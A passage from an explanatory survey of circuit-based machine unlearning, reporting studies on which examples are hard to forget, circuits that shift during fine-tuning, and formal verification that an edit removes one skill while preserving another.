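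The difficulty of unlearning also depends on what the model has to forget. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that examples with long circuits close to the output are harder to remove than examples with short, early circuits. They scored each example by how closely its circuit resembled those of known easy and hard cases. Averaged over four unlearning methods, forgetting scores were 61.1 for the easy set, 57.8 for the standard set and 43.7 for the hard set. Removing the hard examples also did more damage to what the model should have kept.

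### Circuits that move during training

CLUE finds its circuits once, before training begins, and its authors listed this as a limitation. Several of them later studied the problem in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic, and repeatedly searched for each task's circuit during training. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in the effects of all its edges:

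$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_{i,j}\left|I_{ij}^{\text{before}}-I_{ij}^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is the effect of patching the edge from component $i$ to component $j$. Circuits changed substantially, and attention components changed more than MLPs. The measure can't distinguish a circuit that moves from one that stays in place while its edges get stronger. But Chen and colleagues also report that many important components were replaced on a gender task, even though the model already did it well.

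Another experiment compared three kinds of training on Mistral-7B: updating every weight, updating only the 800 components in the original circuit, and updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. Both restricted versions did better than updating every weight, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set, so the benefit seemed to come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. Larger circuits did beat random sets, perhaps because they included more of the components that became important later.

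In a preliminary test on arithmetic, Chen and colleagues trained the whole model, found the circuit in the trained model, then went back to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. This worked much better. The method is impractical because it requires the full training run first, but the result supports their claim that the original circuit was out of date.

They think circuit-based unlearning has looked successful because most studies remove factual knowledge, which depends more on MLPs, and these change more slowly. Their direct evidence for this is thin. When the model had to forget hazardous biology, its error rate on those questions was 73.6% with the circuit and 71.6% with random components. When it had to forget induction, which relies on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The circuit's advantage over random components was larger for biology, as they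 predicted, but it was only two points.

### Proving that a skill is gone

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, use network verification to prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a continuous region. If a positive output $g_A(x)$ means that skill A is active, removal over a region $R$ means

$$g_A(x)\le 0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }R$$

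They also prove that no finite set of fixed tests can guarantee that the skill is gone if the tester sees only the model's outputs. There is always a gap between test points, and three neurons are enough to create a narrow bump in the output that fits inside it, where the skill can survive undetected. Deterministic procedures that choose each test based on earlier results have the same limitation.

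Such gaps can also arise by accident. In three of the 160 small networks that Uddin and colleagues examined, each with four or five inputs, an edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but the verifier found an input where the skill survived. The regions where it survived covered less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. An ordinary user would almost never reach them, but an attacker might search for them.

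The table shows the sizes they reached. The last two columns give how far each input number can move beyond the original region, or from the normal word vectors in the transformers, before the proof stops:

| Network | Size | Removal | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 2 inputs, 16 hidden neurons | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer | 1 layer, 2 heads, 8-number residual stream | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
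| Standard transformer | 2 layers, 4 heads, 64-number residual stream | 0.0091 | 0.0079 |

In the simplified transformer, skill A detects whether the input has more opening than closing quotation marks. Its circuit includes an attention head and three MLP neurons. Switching off only the attention heads, or only the MLP, left the skill active. Removing the whole circuit eliminated skill A for every possible sequence of tokens, but also made skill B less robust. The proof that B worked held up to a distance of 0.0344 before the edit and 0.0125 after it.

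The standard transformer required a method that proves safe but inexact limits on the output. An attack first broke the removal claim at a distance of 0.03, so the true limit is between the certified distance of 0.0091 and 0.03. Even the smallest change from one token to another moves the input by 2.94, far outside the certified distance. Uddin and colleagues also couldn't find a separable circuit for skill A in this model, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead, and their largest proof covers that edit rather than an edit to a circuit.

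A proof also needs an exact definition of the skill. A program can count quotation marks, but nobody has an equally exact rule for deciding whether an answer would help someone carry out a cyberattack.
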